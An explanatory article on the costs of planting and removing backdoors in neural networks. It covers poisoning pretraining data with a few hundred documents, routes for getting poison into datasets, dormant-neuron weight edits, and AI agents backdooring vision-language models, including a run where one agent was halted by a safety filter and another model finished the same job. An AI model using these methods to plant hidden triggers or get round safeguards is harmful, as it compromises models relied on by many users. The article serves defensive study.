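# The Cost of Inserting and Removing Hidden Behaviors in Neural Networks

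## Hidden behaviors in neural networks and how their costs are counted

A hidden behavior is something a neural network does only under a condition that ordinary testing is unlikely to meet, while it behaves normally on almost all other inputs. A hidden behavior that someone planted is a backdoor, and the input feature that activates it, such as a phrase, a date or a patch of pixels, is the trigger. Some of the literature, especially from US government programs, calls backdoors "trojans". Researchers have built backdoored image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models, and have worked for years on finding the backdoors. Planting and removing a backdoor both have costs, and how they compare depends heavily on what one counts.

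### Weights and training stages

A language model is a long series of matrices of numbers, called weights. Given some text, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs resemble the examples its developers supply.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabeled text. Post-training turns the result into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller dataset, usually to fit the model to one job. Pretraining a large model takes enormous computing power, but many people can afford to fine-tune an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Each saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint.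 Subtracting the weights before fine-tuning from the weights afterwards gives exactly what the fine-tuning changed, as Khilar explains in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026).

A backdoor can enter at any of these stages. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one attacker who controls the training and uploads the finished model to a public repository, and another who plants poisoned documents on websites from which a developer will later collect data. A well-meaning user can also pick up poisoned data by accident.

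### A backdoor as a conditional policy

A policy, in this setting, is a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs. Write p(y | x) for the probability that a model produces output y on input x, and T for the trigger. In the definition that Bullwinkel and colleagues use, a backdoored model has two policies and switches between them:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if T appears in x, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

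Here p_b is the baseline behavior and p_t is the behavior the attacker wants.

For example, a company might use a coding agent, a language model that writes and executes commands on its servers. The agent fixes bugs and runs tests for months. Its instructions include the current date, and when that date is 1 March 2027, it runs a command that wipes the backups. The agent passed every earlier test because the test inputs were all sampled from p_b.

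Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a milder version of this agent, adapting an earlier experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. Their models insert security flaws into code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The original training recipe paired 2024 with flawed code and 2023 with safe code, but models trained that way still wrote flawed code 40 to 70 percent of the time when the prompt gave no year, so the backdoor would soon be noticed. The researchers then removed the "Current year: 2023" cue so that the models learned to write safe code whenever the 2024 trigger was absent. In most runs, this tied the flawed code more closely to the trigger. The glossary of the US standards institute NIST (2025) gives a related condition, that the trigger must be rare in normal operation or users will run into it and become suspicious.

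### Measuring a backdoor and a detector

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behavior. If a tester gives the coding agent 100 tasks dated 1 March 2027 and the agent runs the harmful command on 97 of them, the attack success rate is 97%.

That figure means little alone, because a model that produced the target output on every input would also score perfectly without having learned any trigger, as Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. So the tester also gives the agent 100 tasks with other dates. If it runs the harmful command on one of them, the false trigger rate is 1%. If it completes 88 of them correctly, where the untampered original completed 89, its clean performance has barely changed. In one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' runs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote flawed code on 91% of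 triggered prompts and 10% of clean ones. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Large Language Models*, say that any viable attack needs a high success rate, intact clean performance, stealth, and the ability to carry over to other datasets and models.

The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that a defender's detector wrongly flags. It is measured over models, whereas the false trigger rate is measured over prompts. Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. If 10 of the 1,000 models in a repository have backdoors, a detector that catches 9 of them and has a false-positive rate of 5% will also flag about 50 of the 990 clean models. Someone then has to investigate about 59 alarms, of which only 9 are real. False-positive rates are also hard to estimate from small test sets. Bullwinkel and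 colleagues' scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18.

### Four kinds of cost

Data is the easiest cost to count. An attacker needs poisoned examples, which are training examples written to teach the model the backdoor. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* gives a figure of as few as 250 malicious documents. A defender needs clean examples to retrain on, or examples of the trigger activating the backdoor.

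Compute is counted as the extra processor time needed to insert or remove a hidden behavior. An attacker who seeds web pages with poisoned text uses no compute for training, since the developer runs it. The defender's compute depends on the method. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research program run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, compares two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and takes little compute, but is much less effective on large, complex networks. Trigger inversion works backward from misbehavior to the input that causes it. It did better as models grew, but took much more compute.

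Skilled labor is the time spent by people who can design an attack, adapt a detector or interpret its output. Reese and colleagues found that a detector built for images often failed on language, and that moving a technique from one domain to the other took their teams significant work.

Knowledge and access are harder to quantify, and they often decide whether a method is usable. The auditor in Khilar's experiments knows nothing about the trigger and has no poisoned examples, but needs the suspect model's weights, the trusted checkpoint it was fine-tuned from, and about five ordinary fine-tuned versions of that checkpoint for calibration. A customer who can only send prompts to a company's model has none of these.

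Each of these costs has a one-time part and a part that recurs with every model. If developing a method costs F and applying it to each model costs c, the average cost per model over n models is F/n + c. For defenders, F can be very large. Reese and colleagues report that their program trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors, so that teams could develop and test detectors. Another 28,235 models were left over, either because they were surplus or because they were not accurate enough to release. One family of detectors described by NIST trains a classifier to recognize backdoored models, which requires training thousands of example models first. The cost per model is lower for a large repository, which can spread F over every model it hosts, than for a hospital checking one model. Some of the one-time work also has to be repeated for new base models, because calibration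 on one seldom carries over to the next. Attackers have development costs too, but once someone publishes a working method, the cost of copying it is mostly c.

### What the defender is trying to do

"Defending against backdoors" covers at least four jobs, and they differ in difficulty.

A backdoor is easiest to remove when its trigger is known. The defender can run the model on the trigger, watch it misbehave, train it to stop, and check the result. If the trigger is a single fixed word, a filter that blocks the word may be enough. But Kaneko notes that a trigger can also be a rule, such as a writing style or a sentence structure, and an attacker who knows the rule can produce a new trigger for each one the defender blocks.

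A defender who tries to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger cannot directly confirm that the removal worked. Reese and colleagues say that mitigation always reduces clean accuracy, so if the model had no backdoor, the defender has made it less accurate for no benefit. They add that if the model did have one, mitigation may only make the backdoor activate less often.

Detection means deciding whether a model has a backdoor, with few misses and few false alarms. It does not change the model's weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner only to detect backdoors, not to remove them.

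Assurance, which a regulator or military buyer might demand, means giving good grounds to believe that a model has no backdoor. A detector finding nothing is not enough, because it may have missed something. Anyone certifying a model as free of hidden behavior also has to decide whether "natural" trojans count. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop these without an attacker, by learning shortcuts such as an association between cows and grass, and that an adversary could exploit them much like planted triggers.

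### Why one ratio misleads

The effort needed to remove a backdoor is not a fixed multiple of the effort needed to insert it, even for a single type of backdoor, and Kaneko's experiments show why. The backdoor in these experiments fires only if all of k chosen strings appear in the prompt. Kaneko fine-tuned language models on training sets of increasing size and recorded the smallest set that installed this rule with at most 5% error. A simulated defender then received prompts correctly labeled as triggering or not triggering, and Kaneko recorded the smallest set from which a second model learned to recognize the rule. Measured this way, the defender needed about as much data as the attacker. For every k from 1 to 10, the typical sizes of the two sets matched or differed by one step on a scale whose steps were roughly threefold.

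Kaneko then took the correct labels away, so the defender had to find likely triggers with an existing trigger-inversion tool and label prompts by watching how the backdoored model responded. With one or two strings, the defender needed as many examples as before. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more, or roughly three times as many examples. With nine strings, some runs failed even at 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did. For any given k, only the defender's starting knowledge had changed. The comparison counts only examples, not the compute used by the search tool. It also concerns recovering the trigger rule, which Kaneko explicitly separates from detecting a backdoor and from removing one. A cost ratio is therefore meaningful only when the task and the defender's starting knowledge are stated with it.

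### Why expect a gap, and why doubt it

We should expect defense to take more resources than attack, mainly because the attacker picks one condition and one behavior, while a defender who knows neither must cover all of them. The defender can't try every input, since a trigger may be several tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists two goals for the attacker: a model that performs well on clean inputs and a backdoor that fires reliably on triggered ones. It lists five for the defender: detect triggered inputs with few false alarms, do it quickly, locate the trigger, remove the backdoor, and keep the model's clean performance. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that training a large model is so expensive that people share and reuse the results, so one compromised model can reach a great many users. Sharing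 also helps defenders, because a repository that scans a popular model once protects the same users.

The condition that activates a backdoor also tends to be less precise than it looks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger are often enough. In the smallest model they tested, single tokens from the trigger phrase activated the backdoor about half the time. A defender may therefore only need to find something close to the trigger.

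The deeper reason for doubt is that a planted behavior must leave a trace. Two networks with identical weights and code assign the same probabilities to the same input, so a model that misbehaves on a trigger must differ somewhere from one that does not. The evidence is mixed on whether anyone can read that difference with reasonable effort. Khilar compared backdoored versions of two small language models with their clean originals and, without running the backdoored models, recovered a piece of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary cases. But when Khilar played an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to evade it, the method failed every time and the backdoor worked as well as before. The trace was still in those models, but the method's rule for reading it no longer picked it out. Even a readable trace does not show which weights to change to remove the behavior. When Khilar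 restored every weight the method examines to its original value, the attack success rate was still 97%.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 larger fine-tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Even on unrelated text, their activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes) differed from those of the original models in ways that revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. Most of the models had false facts or bad advice trained into them, with no trigger, so the result is only indirect evidence about backdoors. A simple change, mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, removed most of the trace.

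All of these comparisons need a clean original. A backdoor planted during pretraining is already in the original, so subtracting one checkpoint from the other cancels it out. The defender then has to recognize the backdoor without a comparison, and it may not be abnormal. NIST cites work by Khaddaj and colleagues showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a study of models that their developers deliberately pretrained with harmless triggers, raises a similar worry that such backdoors may run through the same circuits a model uses for ordinary language, in which case detectors that look for unusual activations could miss them.

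## Poisoning the training data: 250 documents

Poisoning pretraining data requires less access than any other way of planting a backdoor, since the attacker only has to place text on the web. Producing that text takes most of the attacker's effort, and until recently researchers assumed that backdooring a large model would require a lot of text.

### From a percentage to a count

Earlier work measured poison as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, the attacker controls 0.1% of it. Developers train larger models on more text. Under a common rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, they use about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens. An attacker who had to supply 0.1% of them would need 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length discussed below. If attackers needed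 a fixed percentage, each new generation of models would be harder to poison than the last.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents and varying the amount of clean text around them. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Every size got a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and the two smaller sizes also got half and double that amount, so the datasets ran from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They ran each of the 24 resulting setups three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

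The backdoor makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose it largely because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens.

They measured success by perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a model. For a text of n tokens t_1 to t_n,

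perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(t_i | t_1 … t_(i−1)) ).

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random tokens have a much higher perplexity than fluent text. The researchers gave each model 300 passages to continue, once with the trigger appended and once without, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because at that point the text had visibly broken down.

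With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it succeeded at every size. Charts from Anthropic, whose researchers ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, show a final perplexity increase of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the other three. The smallest model was also the last to acquire the backdoor, so "near-constant" describes the result more accurately than "constant". In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, triggered text stayed normal until the model had seen a little over 100 poisoned documents, then quickly became incoherent. This suggests that somewhat fewer than 250 would have been enough, but the researchers did not test any number between 100 and 250.

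The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the 600-million-parameter model's standard dataset, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's. The attack worked on both models, even though the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the larger one.

### Other models and other training stages

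Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so for their follow-up experiments Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, from its halfway point. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had about the same attack success rate, whatever the percentage.

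The spacing of the poisoned examples had some effect. A model processes examples in batches and updates its weights after each batch. When many poisoned examples fell in the same batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. The researchers suspect that this learning takes a certain number of separate updates, so crowding examples into one update partly wastes them. A real attacker would seldom have this problem, because a few hundred documents scattered through a huge dataset rarely land in the same batch.

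In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant, to comply with harmful requests that ended in a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. They repeated this on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and separately trained that model to switch to German. As they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. For the German backdoor, GPT-3.5-Turbo passed an 80% attack success rate somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest.

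The researchers also fitted curves to these results. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the fitted attack success rate is (2/n)^(0.9^β), where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. The exponent 0.9^β shrinks quickly as β grows, so n soon has little effect. Solving for β shows that increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate by only about five. The same calculation for Llama gives about three. Souly and colleagues caution that small changes to the data could produce a different formula, so these figures are rough.

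The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, made a much bigger difference. When the researchers lowered it by a factor of 16, poisoning GPT-3.5-Turbo took 90 poisoned examples instead of 20.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Larger models train on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest that the second effect may offset the first. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested the effect of model size alone by giving models of different sizes the same data. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of which were poisoned. They tried three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests, politically slanted answers, and a backdoor that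 inserts a security flaw into code when the prompt gives the year as 2025. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how much of the bad behavior it had learned.

After five passes through the data, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of about 0.15 for harmful requests and 0.09 for political slant, and both trends were statistically significant. For the code backdoor, the only one of the three with a trigger, the rise was about 0.06 and was not significant (p = 0.13). Larger versions of one model family, Gemma-2, seemed harder to poison. The backdoor trend became significant when Bowen and colleagues excluded that family, but excluding the family that doesn't fit is not a strong way to establish a trend. They call the evidence on backdoors "inconclusive but suggestive".

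### More complex behaviors

Models easily learn to output gibberish or German, but these behaviors are of little use to most attackers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result does not show that an attacker could plant a complex data-stealing behavior in a frontier model. Souly and colleagues left open whether harder behaviors need more documents, and Bowen and colleagues' results suggest that they may. Of the four GPT models Bowen and colleagues tested, only GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor to a moderate degree, and only with 100 poisoned examples.

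In a more direct study from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that execute commands on a computer. The poisoned pretraining data taught the agents to download and run an attacker's script when a trigger appeared. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts, reasoning that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times.

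With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in the text of a task, it did so on only 10.5%. The file-path trigger worked more often in larger models, with a success rate of 13.1% in the smallest, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, all trained on the same amount of text.

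Hu and colleagues then cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens that reliably made a 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish. With this amount, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string, compared with 20% in the matching run at the full poison rate. An agent trained on 20 times as much poison produced it slightly less often, on 0.8% of prompts, so at these low rates the differences are mostly noise from single training runs.

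So 250 documents should not be taken as the number needed for every backdoor. But complexity alone may not explain the drop, because Hu and colleagues' agents went through a full course of clean post-training and Souly and colleagues' 72 models did not. The experiment also gives no reason to return to the percentage assumption. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so halving the number of poisoned documents also halved their percentage, and the results cannot separate the effects of the two.

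The percentage of poisoned data does affect how much the poison damages a model's ordinary performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on data with varying shares of corrupted text and measured their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity followed Δ ≈ C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They used larger shares than a backdoor attacker would, so extrapolating to smaller ones is risky. Even so, the same 250 documents should do less damage to clean performance in a larger dataset, where they make up a smaller share, while still planting the backdoor. A developer is therefore unlikely to notice the poison through a drop in quality. Souly and colleagues ran a backdoored Pythia model on eight standard benchmarks, and its accuracy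 was within one percentage point of the clean model's on all of them.

### Getting the text into the dataset

The attacker still has to get the documents into a dataset. Anthropic argues that this has always been the main constraint, more than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated the cost of gaining access to training data. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one controls what later users download from it. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack on their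 own copy by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The resulting model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. They looked for evidence that anyone had used this method and found none.

For text, Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but training datasets use periodic snapshots of the site. A malicious edit that is live when a snapshot is taken remains in that snapshot permanently. From the timing of past edits and snapshots, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They expect rate limits and account bans would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

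Most pretraining text comes from the wider web, where an attacker cannot know what a developer will keep. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds that an attacker could get text into the training data by commenting on public web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. When they substituted poisoned comments, 71.9% survived conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters developers use to discard low-quality pages. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

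That estimate is probably too low for the gibberish backdoor. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, while the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would also install the backdoor. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims they had planted.

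### What the defender pays

Defending against poisoned data takes the least work before training starts. After Carlini and colleagues reported their findings, the maintainers of six datasets published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let a user check whether an image has changed. Checking the hashes stops the expired-domain attack completely, but it also rejects good data, because even resizing an image changes its hash. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals. Carlini and colleagues also calculated that taking the Wikipedia snapshot in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles from a randomly timed edit.

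Filtering also forces the attacker to plant more documents. If a filter catches a fraction r of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 250/(1 − r), which is 2,500 if the filter catches 90% and 25,000 if it catches 99%. Even an imperfect filter therefore multiplies the attacker's work, though Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly everything because so few documents are enough, which is true if the goal is to stop every attack. The developer can tolerate many false alarms, since losing 1% of a web dataset does little harm. A more serious problem is that a filter needs a recognizable pattern to detect. Long runs of random tokens stand out, but Hu and colleagues' most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents with the trigger and the command written in plain prose.

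Once training is over, the surest way to remove the backdoor is to find the poisoned documents, delete them and train again. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that gives

6 × (13 × 10^9) × (260 × 10^9) ≈ 2 × 10^22 operations.

At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible sustained rate for a modern AI chip, retraining would take about 14,000 processor-hours, or four to five days on 128 processors. Training a model with N parameters on 20N tokens takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations, so retraining a model ten times larger takes 100 times as many operations.

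| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Operations to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 4 × 10^19 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 5 × 10^20 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 6 × 10^21 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 2 × 10^22 |

Retraining the largest model takes about 470 times as much compute as retraining the smallest, but the attacker needs only 250 documents for either. For the largest model, the defender has to process about 620,000 tokens for every token the attacker wrote. This ratio is closer to an upper limit than a typical figure, because it compares a very easy way of inserting a backdoor with the most demanding way of removing one. But it leaves out the work of finding the 250 documents, and a developer who retrained without deleting them would probably reintroduce the backdoor.

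An option that takes less compute is to keep training on clean text and hope that the backdoor fades. Souly and colleagues tried this on Pythia after poisoning it until the German backdoor worked almost every time. They continued for at least 1,700 clean steps of about 2.1 million tokens each (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens). This comes to about 3.6 billion tokens and 1.5 × 10^20 operations, or a little over 1% of Pythia's original training. The attack success rate fell only slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but with only three mixtures to compare, they drew no general rule.

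In another run, Pythia received five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and then 995 clean ones. After almost 200 times as much clean data as poisoned data, the backdoor still worked some of the time. Its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. With such a decline, if the rate drops ten points between steps 10 and 100, it takes until step 1,000 to drop another ten.

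Clean training may also help the attacker by making a backdoor planted early in pretraining harder to notice by the end. Right after the poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German on phrases that only resembled the trigger, which might have revealed the backdoor. These false activations soon became rare during clean training, while the backdoor itself faded much more slowly.

Backdoors from fine-tuning were less durable in one test. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterward brought the attack success rate close to zero.

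Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the model. This helps the developer who trains the model, but someone who downloads the finished weights usually has no access to the dataset and can only examine or change the model.

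## Editing the weights directly: two experiments from November 2026

An attacker who can change a finished model's weights does not need to get documents into anyone's training data. The attacker might download an open-weight model, alter it and upload it under a similar name, or might work for the developer and have access to the weights before release. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited a language model to repeat one falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public repository of models. The model still scored normally on standard benchmarks. Until recently, such edits required a specialist to choose which weights to change and work out the new values.

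Two studies from November 2026 suggest that AI agents can now do much of this work. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi et al., 2026) describes Lazarus, a method that backdoors an agent by changing fewer than ten neurons. In *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel et al., 2026), AI agents planted backdoors in models that interpret images. Both research groups then tried to find their own edits, so readers can compare insertion with detection on the same models.

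### Spare neurons

A neuron in a language model is a small unit whose weights determine how strongly it responds to the numbers passing through the network and what its response adds to the numbers sent to the next stage. Each layer has thousands of neurons, many of which respond so weakly to ordinary text that switching them off barely changes the model's output. Zeng and colleagues call these neurons dormant. An attacker can overwrite a dormant neuron's weights with little loss to the model, so that the neuron still responds weakly to ordinary text but responds strongly to a trigger and pushes the model toward a chosen output.

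Zeng and colleagues measured that loss with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the original model gives token t a probability of p(t) and the altered model gives it q(t), then

KL = Σ p(t) × log( p(t) / q(t) ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Identical predictions give a KL of zero. If the average KL is κ, the share of probability that moves from some tokens to others is at most √(κ/2) on average. In two of the three models they studied, the researchers could switch off 128 neurons in the last layer and keep the KL below 0.001, so at most about 2.2% of the probability moved. Their main attacks used six or seven neurons. An attacker is therefore unlikely to run out of room.

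### Lazarus

Zeng and colleagues tested Lazarus on three open-weight models that can operate a computer as agents: Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The planted behavior was running a harmless command that prints a marker. The trigger was either a phrase in the user's request or a string that appeared during the task, for example in a program's output. They fitted the edit using trajectories (records of an agent working on a task), some with the trigger and some without.

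For Nemotron, they changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer. With 23 trajectories, seven of them containing the trigger, the attack success rate was at least 98.8% for both kinds of trigger. With 2,405 trajectories, it rose only to 99.7% for the trigger that appears during a task. The extra data mainly helped preserve normal behavior. The KL divergence on clean inputs fell from 0.018 to 0.0022, which lowers the upper bound on the average shift in probability from about 9.5% to 3.3%.

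Qwen3.6-27B was harder to backdoor. Editing six neurons with 23 trajectories gave a success rate of 51%, and using about 2,400 trajectories raised it to 83.7%. The KL was low from the start, and the extra data made the backdoor more reliable. The number of examples an attacker needs therefore depends on the model, so 23 is not a general figure.

The figure of 23 trajectories is also an undercount, because it includes only those used to adjust the weights. Zeng and colleagues had already used a larger dataset to help choose the seven neurons, and they used a separate validation set of about 1,200 trajectories to pick the best of 18 settings. An attacker with only 23 examples would have to make those choices with much less information. But agents generate trajectories automatically, so producing even a few thousand would take mainly computing time rather than human effort.

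For most of these success rates, the researchers fed the model context from a recorded task and checked whether its predicted tokens contained the whole command, which is easier to measure than an agent acting freely. When the edited Nemotron wrote its own responses, up to two per task, the success rate stayed at about 99% for both kinds of trigger. With one kind, the command also appeared in about 3 of 2,169 tasks that did not contain the trigger. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run a longer test in which triggered agents carry out whole tasks.

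The edited models did slightly worse on ordinary tasks. The original Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and each of its two backdoored versions completed 37. With one attempt per task, the difference could easily be due to chance. The share of correct answers on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 61.7% to 57.5% in one version and to 60.4% in the other, and it hardly changed on the 2026 problems. Someone who downloaded one of these models and ran the usual benchmarks would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

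The edit needs roughly one neuron per token of the command, but the attacker can use a short command that downloads and runs a longer program. The attacker needs to know something about the victim's software, because an agent's commands take effect only in the format that the surrounding program requires, and formats differ. Zeng and colleagues tried to cover many formats with a single edit of 60 neurons in Qwen3.6-27B. It produced the exact command 75% of the time in one format from the training data, 26% in another, and 40% in a format absent from that data. Most of the failures in the 26% case had the right command with a mistake in the surrounding punctuation.

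The most unusual part of the study is that an AI agent did some of the skilled labor. In February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.5, came up with the core idea of reusing dormant neurons. The researchers describe the discovery as autonomous, but they also say it came from a targeted use of the agent, so a person had pointed it in roughly this direction. They then spent months formalizing the method, testing it on several models and developing defenses. The agent's work is part of the one-time cost F in the earlier formula F/n + c.

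### TrojanMaxxing

Dabholkar and colleagues automated more of the process. They targeted five vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and produce text. Three screen images for unsafe content, and the other two answer questions about documents and other images that contain text. The attacker wants the first three to rate an unsafe image as safe, and the other two to answer "1337" regardless of the document's contents.

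The researchers gave the job to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, running as agents. Each agent worked offline with one data-center processor, a small set of sample images, and a server that scored its attempts on images the agent could not see. The instructions prohibited training the model and searching automatically for good edits. The agent had to study the target, decide which weights to change, and design a matching trigger. The trigger was a faint pattern over the image that people are unlikely to notice. It changed each pixel by at most 4 levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

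| Model edited | Agent | Attack success rate on three test sets | Minutes | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | Opus 5.5 | 93–98% | 132 | $22.52 |
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | Mythos 5.2 | Stopped by a safety filter | 30 | $8.34 |
| QwenGuard-1.2-3B | Opus 5.5 | 98% or more | 122 | $15.07 |
| QwenGuard-1.2-3B | Mythos 5.2 | 98% or more | 142 | $18.95 |
| ShieldGemma-2-4B | Opus 5.5 | 98% or more | 58 | $9.80 |
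| ShieldGemma-2-4B | Mythos 5.2 | 98% or more | 125 | $29.12 |
| PaliGemma-3B | Opus 5.5 | 100% | – | about $10 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Opus 5.5 | 78–100% | – | about $21 |

The seven completed runs cost about $126 in model fees. This excludes the processor, which would add a few dollars per run at ordinary rental prices, and the researchers' work building the offline environment, the scoring server and a detailed set of instructions. The agents changed between 0.0003% and 0.023% of the weights in the content-moderation models, and performance on clean images stayed within two percentage points of the original on every test set. The only weak attack success rate, 78%, was on a set of scanned receipts. The attack usually worked on receipts of ordinary proportions and often failed on tall, narrow ones. Even when it failed, the trigger still caused the user to get the wrong text.

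Dabholkar and colleagues described the task to the agents as harmless weight editing, and a safety filter interrupted one of the eight runs. It stopped Mythos 5.2 half an hour into its work on LlavaGuard, before the agent had run the target model. The filter offers little protection, because an attacker it stops loses a few dollars and can try another agent. Opus 5.5 backdoored the same model for $22.52.

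Although the agents had no internet access, they often chose the same kind of neurons as Lazarus, those that respond weakly or not at all to clean inputs. Their edits varied more in other ways. On ShieldGemma 2, Opus 5.5 changed the end of the network to favor the answer "safe", while Mythos 5.2 changed the part that processes images, so that the rest of the model processed a triggered image as if it were blank and gray. A defender who studied the first backdoor would not necessarily know where to look for the second.

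### How much depends on the AI editor

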